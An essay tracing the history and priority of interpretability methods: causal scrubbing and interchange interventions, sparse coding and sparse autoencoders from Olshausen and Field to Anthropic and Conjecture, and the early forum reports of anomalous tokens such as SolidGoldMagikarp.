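Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing differ mainly in which swaps they allow. In the adding network, an interchange intervention can take the stored sum from any input. If it comes from (4, 5, 6), the output for (1, 2, 3) should change from 6 to 12. Causal scrubbing allows only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, so the sum has to come from an input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8).

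Because of this restriction, causal scrubbing scores one kind of bad explanation too highly. Suppose someone claims that every part of a network passes the entire input along. No two different inputs count as equivalent under this claim, so causal scrubbing can't swap anything, and the claim gets a perfect score.

Causal scrubbing is also stricter when one part affects the output by more than one route. If part B affects the output both directly and through part C, an ordinary swap replaces B once, for both routes. Scrubbing gives each route its own copy of B, and the copies can come from different inputs, which can expose mistakes that an ordinary swap would miss. However, the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

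Scrubbing also compares averages, while the other methods measure the error on each input and then average the errors. Suppose the model's loss is 0.2 on one input and 1.0 on another, and scrubbing swaps the two losses. The average is still 0.6, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the scrubbed model behaves quite differently on both inputs.

Early papers by Geiger's group replaced only one part at a time, a further difference that has since disappeared. Jenner and colleagues found a simple case in which this method fails to detect a false explanation. A network runs five identical copies of a check for whether a number is between 5 and 10, and goes with the majority. According to the false explanation, two of the copies check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both, with four votes needed for a yes.

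No single swap can reveal the mistake, because the network's other four copies outvote the changed one and the false explanation predicts the same answer. But suppose the input is 7 and we replace the two supposed "at least 5" copies with their values for the input 2. Both the explanation and the network then have three yes votes, but the explanation predicts a no, while the network answers yes because three is a majority.

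Causal scrubbing allowed simultaneous swaps from the start. Geiger's group allowed them in newer papers, including a January 2023 preprint that appeared a month after the causal scrubbing post. Jenner and colleagues concluded that the methods were more similar than their original descriptions suggested and would often give similar results in practice.

*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, a January 2023 preprint, presented several older methods, including causal mediation analysis, as special cases of causal abstraction. Its summary of these cases did not mention causal scrubbing. In the final version, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Geiger and co-authors (2025) extended the theory to more kinds of intervention and added causal scrubbing, activation patching, path patching and causal tracing to the list. In a talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability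 via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger said, as a "hot take", that the framework covers everything in mechanistic interpretability.

This claim is about theory and doesn't settle priority. A general framework can cover a method that the framework's creators hadn't thought of, and the 2025 theory is broader than the one available to Redwood in 2022. The case for Geiger's priority rests on the 2020 and 2021 papers, which already contain the plan the two methods share.

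### A citation that the authors forgot

The scrubbing post relates the method to ablation experiments, to Meng's causal tracing and to another alignment group's theory of "heuristic explanations". It doesn't mention Geiger's group or Vig's. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, includes a call for applications to a Redwood programme by November 8. It also discusses related work without mentioning either group, so the authors didn't cut the references between that draft and the post.

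One commenter wrote under the post that the method seemed very similar to recent work from Stanford. Another, apparently one of the authors, replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. A third, who later helped write the 2023 comparison, listed four differences and judged that all of them lay in how the two groups had implemented "fundamentally the same idea".

Geiger's work came up again in the comments on a later post that accused alignment researchers of insularity. A reader who agreed suggested that causal scrubbing might be another rediscovery. One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that they had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work before writing their post and considered their method importantly different. The author added that they seemed to have forgotten to cite it ("whoops") and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

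This reply rules out rediscovery. It is good evidence because the author had nothing to gain from admitting to having heard of Geiger, and could have denied it to look innocent.

Uncredited borrowing is harder to rule out. The authors knew about interchange interventions and used something very close to them without a citation, but that doesn't show they took the idea from them. They say in the post that work by Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien on a circuit in GPT-2 "strongly inspired" causal scrubbing, and they criticise Meng's version of patching in some detail, so they could have got the idea of swapping activations elsewhere. None of the other methods in the 2023 comparison has separate copies for each route, so that feature appears to be original. The available evidence supports only a charge of careless citation, which the authors admitted.

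## Sparse coding of learned representations before 2022

Sparse coding describes each item in a dataset as a combination of a few patterns or directions from a large dictionary, which an algorithm learns from the data. From 2022, alignment researchers used a relative of this method, the sparse autoencoder, to separate features that language models store in superposition. By then academics had been working on sparse coding for more than 25 years, first with photographs, then with word vectors and finally with the activations of a transformer. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a "longstanding interest" of academics who interpret language models. Those academics usually cited the work they built on, so the method is fairly easy to trace from one paper to the next.

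### A dictionary with more entries than dimensions

Say we have a set of data vectors with n numbers each. We want a dictionary of m directions such that a weighted sum of just a few of them comes close to any vector in the set. If m is larger than n, the dictionary is "overcomplete". A common way to learn one is to look for the dictionary and the weights that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ )

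where

- xᵢ is the i-th data vector
- D is the dictionary, a matrix with n rows and m columns, in which each column is one entry
- αᵢ is the code for xᵢ, a list of m weights, one for each entry
- Dαᵢ is the weighted sum of entries, which should resemble xᵢ
- ‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the two
- ‖αᵢ‖₁ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the weights without their signs
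- λ sets how much the penalty counts against the error.

The L1 penalty favours codes that use few entries. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their penalties are 1 and 1.42. We also have to limit the length of the dictionary entries. Otherwise the algorithm could double every entry and halve every weight, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

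The algorithm usually alternates between two steps. It holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best code for each vector, then holds the codes fixed and adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error.

To see what the codes look like, take the three directions that illustrated superposition earlier, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), as a finished dictionary. When features A and B are both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). Reading each feature by multiplication gave 0.5 for A and for B, half their true strengths. Infinitely many codes reproduce this vector exactly. With λ = 0.1, three of them cost:

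| Weights on A, B, C | Error | λ × L1 penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The code with the lowest total of error and penalty is wrong, because it represents the vector as a negative amount of C. Many researchers therefore allow only weights of zero or more. The best code is then (0.9, 0.9, 0), which has an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Sparse coding now finds the right two features, but at nine tenths of their strength, because the L1 penalty also applies to features that are present. It still fails when all three features occur together, as reading by multiplication did.

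### From photographs to word vectors

Some cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to patterns with a particular position, orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether a brain would develop such cells simply by describing natural scenes sparsely. They learned 192 patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels taken from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the learned patterns had a definite position, orientation and scale, much like the patterns the cells prefer. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the patterns with the most variance, had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch.

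Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns. They tried three penalties, including L1, and got similar results with each, though the main experiment did not use L1. That experiment learned 192 patterns, fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but the method also allowed overcomplete dictionaries, which have more patterns than pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they focused particularly on these.

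Language researchers wanted sparse codes for a different reason, which was to make word vectors easier to interpret. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give every word a vector, often of 300 numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Related words get similar vectors, but a person can't tell what any one number stands for. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell had already produced more readable vectors in 2012 by factorising a table of how often words occur together, allowing only sparse codes without negative weights.

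Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) started from finished word vectors instead in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*. They minimised the objective above, plus a small penalty on the size of the dictionary, and turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, of which more than 90 percent were zeros. The sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher on average across four sets of word vectors and seven benchmark tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic.

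To check whether people could interpret the new dimensions, the researchers used a "word intrusion" test. A judge sees five words, four that rank highest on one dimension and one that ranks low. If the dimension has a clear meaning, the odd word should be easy to spot. Judges found it 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

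### Five atoms for the word "tie"

A word with several meanings still gets only one vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argued that this vector is close to a sum of the vectors the separate meanings would have had, each weighted by that meaning's share of the word's uses.

They proved this for a simplified model of how people produce text, in which a topic drifts slowly and speakers choose words that fit it. In that model, a word's vector is the average of the vectors of the words around it, apart from a fixed linear adjustment. If "tie" meant clothing in 60 percent of its uses and a drawn match in the other 40, averaging over all its uses would give 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the match vector.

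To test the prediction, they replaced two unrelated words with a single invented word throughout a large text, trained a vector for the invented word and compared that vector with the predicted sum. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. It stayed above 0.7 even with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary.

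Recovering the meanings is harder, because there are endless ways to break one vector into a sum. Arora and colleagues addressed this by decomposing all the words together. A direction for clothing has to help explain "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", which rules out most of the arbitrary ways of splitting "tie". They learned about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and let each word use at most five. This fixed limit replaced the L1 penalty. For "tie", the five atoms were near words for clothes, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom looks like a mistake, and they warned that the last one or two atoms often were.

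They also invented a test called the police lineup, in which an algorithm must pick the real meanings of a word such as "bat" from a list that also includes meanings of other words. When their method chose four meanings from a list of 20, 65 percent of its choices were right, and it found 75 percent of the real meanings. Graduate students who weren't native speakers of English did about as well. Word vectors made by Murphy's method scored 25 and 28 points lower. However, English has far more than 2,000 word meanings, so the 2,000 atoms were too coarse to represent them alone, and the lineup algorithm also used the word's own vector.

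Arora and colleagues wrote that a word's meanings lie in "linear superposition" in its vector, a phrase that Olshausen and Field had used for images. In both papers, it means a weighted sum. The superposition hypothesis about neural networks is a stronger claim, though Arora's 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions must overlap in the way it describes. The polysemy in the title of Arora's paper is that of words, not neurons. Arora and colleagues name Faruqui's paper as an inspiration and cite Olshausen and Field for sparse coding, so they didn't rediscover either.

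### An autoencoder for word vectors

Sparse coding has to solve a small optimization problem for every new vector. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, instead trained a network to produce the code in one step. Their autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is a word vector of 300 numbers, z is a code of 1,000 numbers, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary. The function f replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

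Subramanian and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with two others. The first applies to any unit whose average value over all words exceeds 0.15. A unit could stay under that limit by being slightly active for every word, so the second penalty adds z(1 − z) for each unit and word, where z is the unit's value for that word. For example, a unit with the value 0.5 for each of four words and a unit with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 both average 0.5, but the first adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to this penalty and the second adds nothing. Subramanian and colleagues had also tried L1, but to make the units as coherent as their own penalties did, it had to be so strong that the network rebuilt the word vectors poorly.

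In the word intrusion test run by Subramanian's group, crowd workers picked out the odd word 68 percent of the time for the autoencoder's codes based on GloVe vectors and 75 percent for those based on word2vec. The original vectors scored 23 and 26 percent, and Faruqui's method scored 28 and 42 percent. Faruqui's group reported 71 percent for its own method, but it tested the dimensions with the highest variance, while Subramanian's group tested a random sample of dimensions. The percentages from the two papers are therefore not comparable, though the large gaps within Subramanian's test are good evidence for the autoencoder.

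Larger codes, with 2,000 or more units, were easier to interpret but did much worse on practical tasks. At the extreme, a code that gave every word its own unit would be perfectly readable but of little practical use.

Subramanian and colleagues credit the sparse autoencoder to lecture notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. Their paper dealt with word vectors, but they ended it by saying that they were already investigating sparsity at several hidden layers of "more sophisticated networks".

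### From "apple" to the inside of BERT

Olshausen returned to the subject with Zhang, Chen and colleagues in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), which used overcomplete sparse coding with non-negative weights to split word vectors into dictionary entries, or factors. They named each factor after the words that used it most. The vector for "apple" contained factors for technology, fruit, dessert and living things. The vector for "so" unexpectedly contained a German factor, probably because "so" is also a German word and the training text included some German. Just under 10 percent of the factors had no meaning they could identify.

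They also edited words by adding factors to their vectors. The vector for "king" plus four times the "female" factor was closest to "queen", and adding the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" in the same way gave "ambulance". This showed that the factors could change a word's meaning in predictable ways, though they tested this only by looking up the nearest word in a fixed list, without running a language model.

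Two years later, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to BERT. Yubei Chen and Olshausen worked on both papers. Researchers had mostly studied transformers with probes, which can only check for structure that someone has thought to look for. Yun's group hoped that a dictionary would also find structure nobody expected.

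"Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning" (Yun et al., 2021) learned a single overcomplete dictionary, shared across layers, from the 768-number vectors that BERT computes for each token at each of its 12 layers. Because of the residual stream, Yun et al. expected a dictionary element that appears in an early layer to persist in later ones. They gave common words less weight so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate the dictionary. Training took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

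They interpreted each factor by reading the passages in which its weight was highest. Many of the factors made sense when read this way, whereas the dimensions of BERT's own vectors had not. One factor corresponded to "left" as a verb, as in "the mob eventually left". In the input to the first layer, its weight was no higher for the verb than for other uses of "left", but by layer 4 the weight separated the verb from the other uses almost completely. In a test on this one word, a simple classifier that used only the factor's weight scored 96.5 out of 100 at recognising the verb, against 96.3 for a BERT model retrained to label parts of speech.

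Some factors developed in later layers. One responded to unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its top 200 passages matched this pattern at layer 6, but 64.5 percent did at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10. Another factor, at layer 10, responded to repeated phrases regardless of the words.

To test whether one factor represented strings of adjectives, the group edited the text and measured the factor's weight. It was 9.5 for a passage describing an album as full of "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. Unflattering adjectives lowered it to 8.2 and neutral ones to 6.2, while an unrelated sentence gave 0. The factor evidently responded to the grammatical pattern and somewhat to the tone. Other labels had less support. For example, the top passages for a factor labelled "male name" included one about a mushroom and another about a dinosaur.

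### What was still missing at the end of 2021

Most parts of the later method had been published by the end of 2021, but no single paper in this line of work contained all of them. The objective and the overcomplete dictionary were well established. Subramanian and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. Yun and colleagues had decomposed a transformer's activations and interpreted individual dictionary entries using the passages that activated them most.

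Nobody in this line of work had trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer's activations. Yun's group computed its codes with an iterative solver that ran for up to 1,000 steps on each batch. The group didn't cite *SPINE*, although Zhang and colleagues had cited it in 2019. It also studied only BERT, not a text-generating model like GPT-2.

Yun's group changed BERT's input and observed the factors, but never changed a factor inside BERT to see the effect on the output. Vig's and Geiger's groups had been running such experiments on other activations since 2020. Yun's group also found that single dimensions of BERT's vectors were meaningless, but didn't propose the superposition hypothesis to explain why.

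## Sparse autoencoders for superposition, 2022 onward

Two groups developed sparse autoencoders for language models within about a year of each other, both starting from the same Anthropic paper. They read, commented on and cited each other's work, so it is fairly clear who knew what.

### The problem Anthropic posed

Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) in September of that year. They wanted to see whether training alone would lead a network to store features in superposition. Their toy network receives a list x of feature strengths, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

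h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and training adjusts W and b to make x̂ resemble x. Each feature is usually absent and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two numbers, with each feature present 5 percent of the time. It arranged them as a pentagon. When the researchers made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two pairs of opposite directions.

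The researchers could check these results because they had chosen the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models without superposition, finding the overlapping directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. They wrote that finding the directions afterwards "appears to be a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", though it could be an enormous one, with data on millions of neurons over billions of tokens. They presented sparse coding as an existing technique and left open which version to use.

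### Conjecture's interim report

Three months later, Conjecture's interim report on the Alignment Forum, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, proposed a very simple version. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge trained an autoencoder with a single hidden layer, much like the one Subramanian's group had used on word vectors in 2017. They used an L1 penalty, which Subramanian's group had tried but liked less than its own penalties. The report cites Olshausen and Field for sparse coding but doesn't mention Subramanian's group or the dictionary that Yun's group learned from BERT.

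Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested the autoencoder on artificial activations. They made up twice as many features as there were dimensions and combined a few at a time, with some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. To measure how well the autoencoder recovered the features, they introduced the mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, this takes the dictionary entry closest to it in direction, then averages the similarities:

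MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

where the gᵢ are the n true features and the dⱼ are the dictionary entries. Suppose the true features are the three directions from the earlier examples, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and the autoencoder learns B and C exactly but learns (0.8, 0.6) instead of A. The best matches are then 0.8, 1 and 1, and the MMCS is 0.93.

The autoencoder recovered the true features almost perfectly, which slightly surprised the researchers. It was trained only to rebuild its input with few entries, which it could conceivably have done using the wrong directions. When the L1 penalty was too weak, it did rebuild the data well with wrong directions. But the penalty worked over an almost tenfold range, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still contained nearly all the features. The researchers acknowledge in their report that a textbook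 by John Wright and Yi Ma already contained a proof that L1 minimisation can recover such features. They mainly wanted to tell others that "no fancy sparse coding methods are needed".

They then applied the autoencoder to a six-layer language model with a residual stream of 256 numbers. They had no list of true features to compare against, so they relied on indirect signs of success. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. If both are large enough, they should contain the same features, and two wrong dictionaries are unlikely to match. Agreement identified the correct settings on the artificial data, but on the language model, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features.

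The report also offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features in superposition. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many readers took it too seriously. In December 2022, Conjecture had a demonstration on artificial data but only preliminary results for language models.

### From the update to the replications

*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted in April 2023, reported work done mostly in January and February. Their language model results improved when they chose a much smaller model, which still had six layers but a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. They also made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions.

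The results for the two kinds of data now looked much more alike. The researchers suspected that they hadn't trained the earlier autoencoders for long enough. They very tentatively estimated that one layer with 64 neurons had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The slides include a random sample of 31 features, six of which the researchers marked as polysemantic or possibly so. Others in the sample look mixed too, such as one for both the token "rational" and the concept of a terrorist.

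Conjecture's code was proprietary, so anyone who wanted to build on the work had to write their own. In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith replicated the experiments on artificial data and published their code. Adam Shai and Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had also replicated them by then.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) recounts what followed. Robert Huben produced another partial replication, and Smith found interpretable features in a feed-forward layer of a six-layer model, including one for the dollar sign in mathematical typesetting. Smith then moved on to the residual stream, and Cunningham showed that the features scored as more interpretable than neurons on automated tests. They reported these results on the forums over the summer. In September, Huben, Smith and Cunningham released a paper with Aidan Ewart and the project's supervisor, Sharkey.

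### Why Anthropic chose the same method

Anthropic was slower to settle on sparse autoencoders. In *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), its interpretability team wrote that it was now concentrating on finding directions in ordinary models. The team noted that Sharkey's group had also investigated this and given it helpful comments, and it credited the group with the MMCS measure. Its own experiments used more conventional dictionary learning. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah listed several worries about such methods and thought these favoured autoencoders like Sharkey's, but the team had found sparse autoencoders "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters".

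By October the team had chosen the autoencoder anyway, for two reasons. It could handle very large datasets, and a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself could not use. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a model's feed-forward layers, so it should be about as good as they are at recovering overlapping features.

The team had also given up on training models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that has a single neuron, which can only be on or off. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature is always followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to either of the first two features,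 the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though no two features occur together.

### The September and October papers compared

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied existing models with several layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues, whose paper came out on October 4, trained their own one-layer model and examined it in much more detail.

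| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open models | A one-layer transformer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 numbers | A feed-forward layer with 512 neurons |
| Activation vectors used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | Half to eight times the number of dimensions | 512 to 131,072 entries, with most analysis on 4,096 |
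| Judges of interpretability | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | One of the authors, and Claude |
| Cost of using the reconstruction | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 in one test | 21 percent of the layer's benefit lost with 4,096 entries |

Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and write an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used it to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. In the early layers, the features scored far higher on average than those from older methods such as principal components analysis, but in the last layer they scored hardly any higher.

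They also changed features inside the model, which Yun's group had not done with BERT. In one experiment the model had to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives somebody a snack. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Bob with Vanessa in a second copy of the sentence, then copied the values of selected features from that run into the original:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

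Here x is the residual stream vector in the original run, x′ is the edited version, cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are the strengths of feature j in the original and Vanessa runs, and fⱼ is the feature's direction. This is activation patching applied to individual features, and the paper cites Vig's group for it. Bringing the model's predictions close to those for the Vanessa sentence took fewer patches with these features than with principal components.

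In Anthropic's study, a member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered the whole range of activity, since a neuron can seem to have one meaning if you look only at its strongest responses. On a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. This person rated only 162 features and neurons, but Claude's automated ratings were also higher for the features.

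One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded in the same way, and the team found a very similar feature in a second model trained from a different random start.

Both methods lose information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Anthropic compared using the reconstruction with switching off the feed-forward layer completely. The reconstruction worsened its model's predictions 21 percent as much with 4,096 entries and 5.5 percent as much with 131,072.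 The two measures aren't comparable, so they don't show which autoencoder was better.

### What Anthropic meant by "independently"

Cunningham and colleagues introduce their method as "Building on Sharkey et al." and later write that the interim report motivated their work. They date the report to 2023, a few months too late. Sharkey was involved in both the report and the paper, so the paper partly continues his own work. Cunningham and colleagues also describe their approach as similar to that of Yun's group and cite Olshausen and Field for the underlying problem, but they don't cite any of the word-vector papers.

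Bricken and colleagues give a longer history, which includes the groups of Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang and Yun. They mistakenly describe Conjecture's six-layer model as having one layer. They also call Yun's dictionary "undercomplete", although it had more entries than BERT's vectors have dimensions. This second mistake makes Yun's work look less similar to their own than it was.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) mentions interim reports that "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach in response to Toy Models". Yet Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had thanked Bricken for comments in their December 2022 report. In an appendix, they also tested an idea from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, that autoencoders trained to remove noise from their inputs learn sparse features.

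So Bricken knew of the Conjecture project about ten months before Anthropic's paper appeared, and the Conjecture researchers knew Bricken's earlier work. The acknowledgments don't show who suggested what. Bricken could have learned of the method from a draft, or could already have been considering something similar, as the 2022 paper might suggest. Anthropic's statement of contributions says that Bricken "initially implemented and advocated for sparse autoencoders" there, but gives no date.

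Bricken and colleagues applied the word "independently" to the forum reports, meaning that Sharkey's group took up the approach by itself after reading Anthropic's first paper. They didn't claim to have developed their own autoencoder without knowing about the group's report, and the May update shows they knew about it. They also wrote that Sharkey's group "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", while Anthropic had been exploring it as one of several options. Because this concession went against their own interest, it is good evidence that Conjecture committed to the method first.

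The two projects are best described as near-simultaneous work by groups that were in contact. Neither rediscovered the other's method. Anthropic cited the report repeatedly, so a charge of uncredited borrowing would fail.

### How later papers divide the credit

Later papers usually cite several contributors, but which ones they cite depends on the paper's subject. Papers about the autoencoder as a tool often cite the forum report alongside other papers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites Elhage, Sharkey, Cunningham and Bricken together, in date order. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, lists the forum report first, then the two 2023 papers.

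More mathematical papers tend to cite older work. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites Yun's group for lifting representations out of superposition, and traces compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to work from 1939. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) credits Elhage's group with superposition, but notes that Olshausen and Field, and David Donoho and Michael Elad in 2003, had studied the same question for sparse vectors. But *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites Anthropic's first paper and a work it abbreviates as "SBM22", which matches the initials and year of the interim report.

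*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that AI safety researchers "imported" compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics. "Imported" is more accurate than "rediscovered" because Anthropic's 2022 paper and the interim report both presented sparse coding as an existing technique.

The conference version of the September 2023 paper lists Huben first, so Cunningham and colleagues (2023) and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) are the same paper. A reader who doesn't know this could count it twice.

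What these people deserve credit for also depends on whether the dictionary entries are the model's own features. In the 2025 paper on random transformers, common quality measures came out broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had run a related check by shuffling their model's weights, and most of the resulting features either responded to single tokens or made little sense to them. Their check relied on people reading the features, so the automated measures may miss a difference that people can see.

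Anthropic researchers wrote in January 2024 that it was an open question whether features were more than a "pragmatically useful abstraction". Sharkey thought that sparse autoencoders probably don't learn the features that matter most to how a network functions, and in 2025 he co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If these doubts are right, nobody has yet done what the interim report's title described, which was to take a language model's true features out of superposition. The credit would be for introducing a useful tool.

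### Why there was so little to fight over

Nobody could claim the whole idea, because academics had already published most parts of the method and Anthropic had publicly proposed applying sparse coding to superposition before Conjecture tried it. The remaining work was to show that a simple autoencoder was enough, to make it work on real language models, and to establish in detail that the features were meaningful. Each group could claim one of these achievements without disputing the others' claims.

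Conjecture also published the interim report early so that others could start extracting features as soon as possible, and the report acknowledged that its language model results were incomplete. In a later review, Sharkey estimated that the report had sped up the research by between 0.1 and 4 months, and he took the two 2023 papers as partial support for Conjecture's policy of releasing quick, rough results. He may therefore have viewed Anthropic's paper more favorably than someone who had expected to keep the method to themselves.

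It probably helped that the two groups talked to each other. Cunningham's group thanked Adam Jermyn of Anthropic for feedback, and Anthropic thanked Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart, along with Bruno Olshausen, whose work on sparse coding with Field was by then 27 years old. Private resentment would not appear in acknowledgements, so this record can only show that there was no public quarrel.

The closest thing to a priority dispute took place under the interim report. A reader's review had apparently described the work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey replied that, given the timing, neither the report nor the Cunningham paper could reasonably be called a reproduction. The reader apologised for confusing the chronology, rewrote the review and added, "So I'm now more impressed with this paper."

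## Anomalous tokens and narrowed outputs first reported on forums, 2022–2026

Sometimes the first person to publish has only noticed something odd. In November 2022 janus, who wrote *Simulators*, reported that one of OpenAI's models gave almost the same answer every time it got the same question. Three months later, two other researchers reported that OpenAI's models couldn't repeat certain words. Academics have since confirmed both behaviors. The two researchers' explanation for the unrepeatable words held up, but janus had blamed a training method that OpenAI hadn't used on that model.

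### The word that came back as "distribute"

Cooper and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, posted on LessWrong in February 2023, described "a previously undocumented failure mode" of GPT-2 and GPT-3. (Jessica Cooper was then publishing as Jessica Rumbelow, the name that later papers cite.) The two had been working on prompt generation, which means searching automatically for the input most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. As part of this they sorted the tokens of GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, into groups with similar vectors. The same strange strings kept turning up near the center of the whole vocabulary, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". (The space at the front is part of the token.)

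OpenAI's models failed to repeat the anomalous tokens when asked. They returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "Deity" for " Dragonbound". Other attempts produced evasions or insults, such as "You are a banana".

With many of the strings, GPT-3 also often gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one, so the answer should stay the same. Cooper and Watkins guessed that the top tokens had such similar probabilities that tiny rounding errors decided which ranked highest.

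One reader commented that an academic paper from 2019 had already described much the same way of searching for prompts. Another skimmed that paper and found nothing in it like the strange tokens, so apparently only the post's prompt search had a precedent.

### How a username gets its own token

The eventual explanation concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build it before training the model, often from different text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often, merges it into a new token and repeats until the vocabulary is full. In "low lower lowest", it might first merge "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w". A string that occurs often enough in the tokenizer's text becomes a single token, even if it is rare elsewhere.

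SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user who belonged to a group that counted upwards, one number per post, so the name appeared on a huge number of pages. Evidently, the text used to build the tokenizer included those pages, but the text used to train the model left most of them out. The model therefore had a token for the name but almost no examples of its use. Training had barely adjusted the token's vector, so the later layers received an input they had hardly been trained to process.

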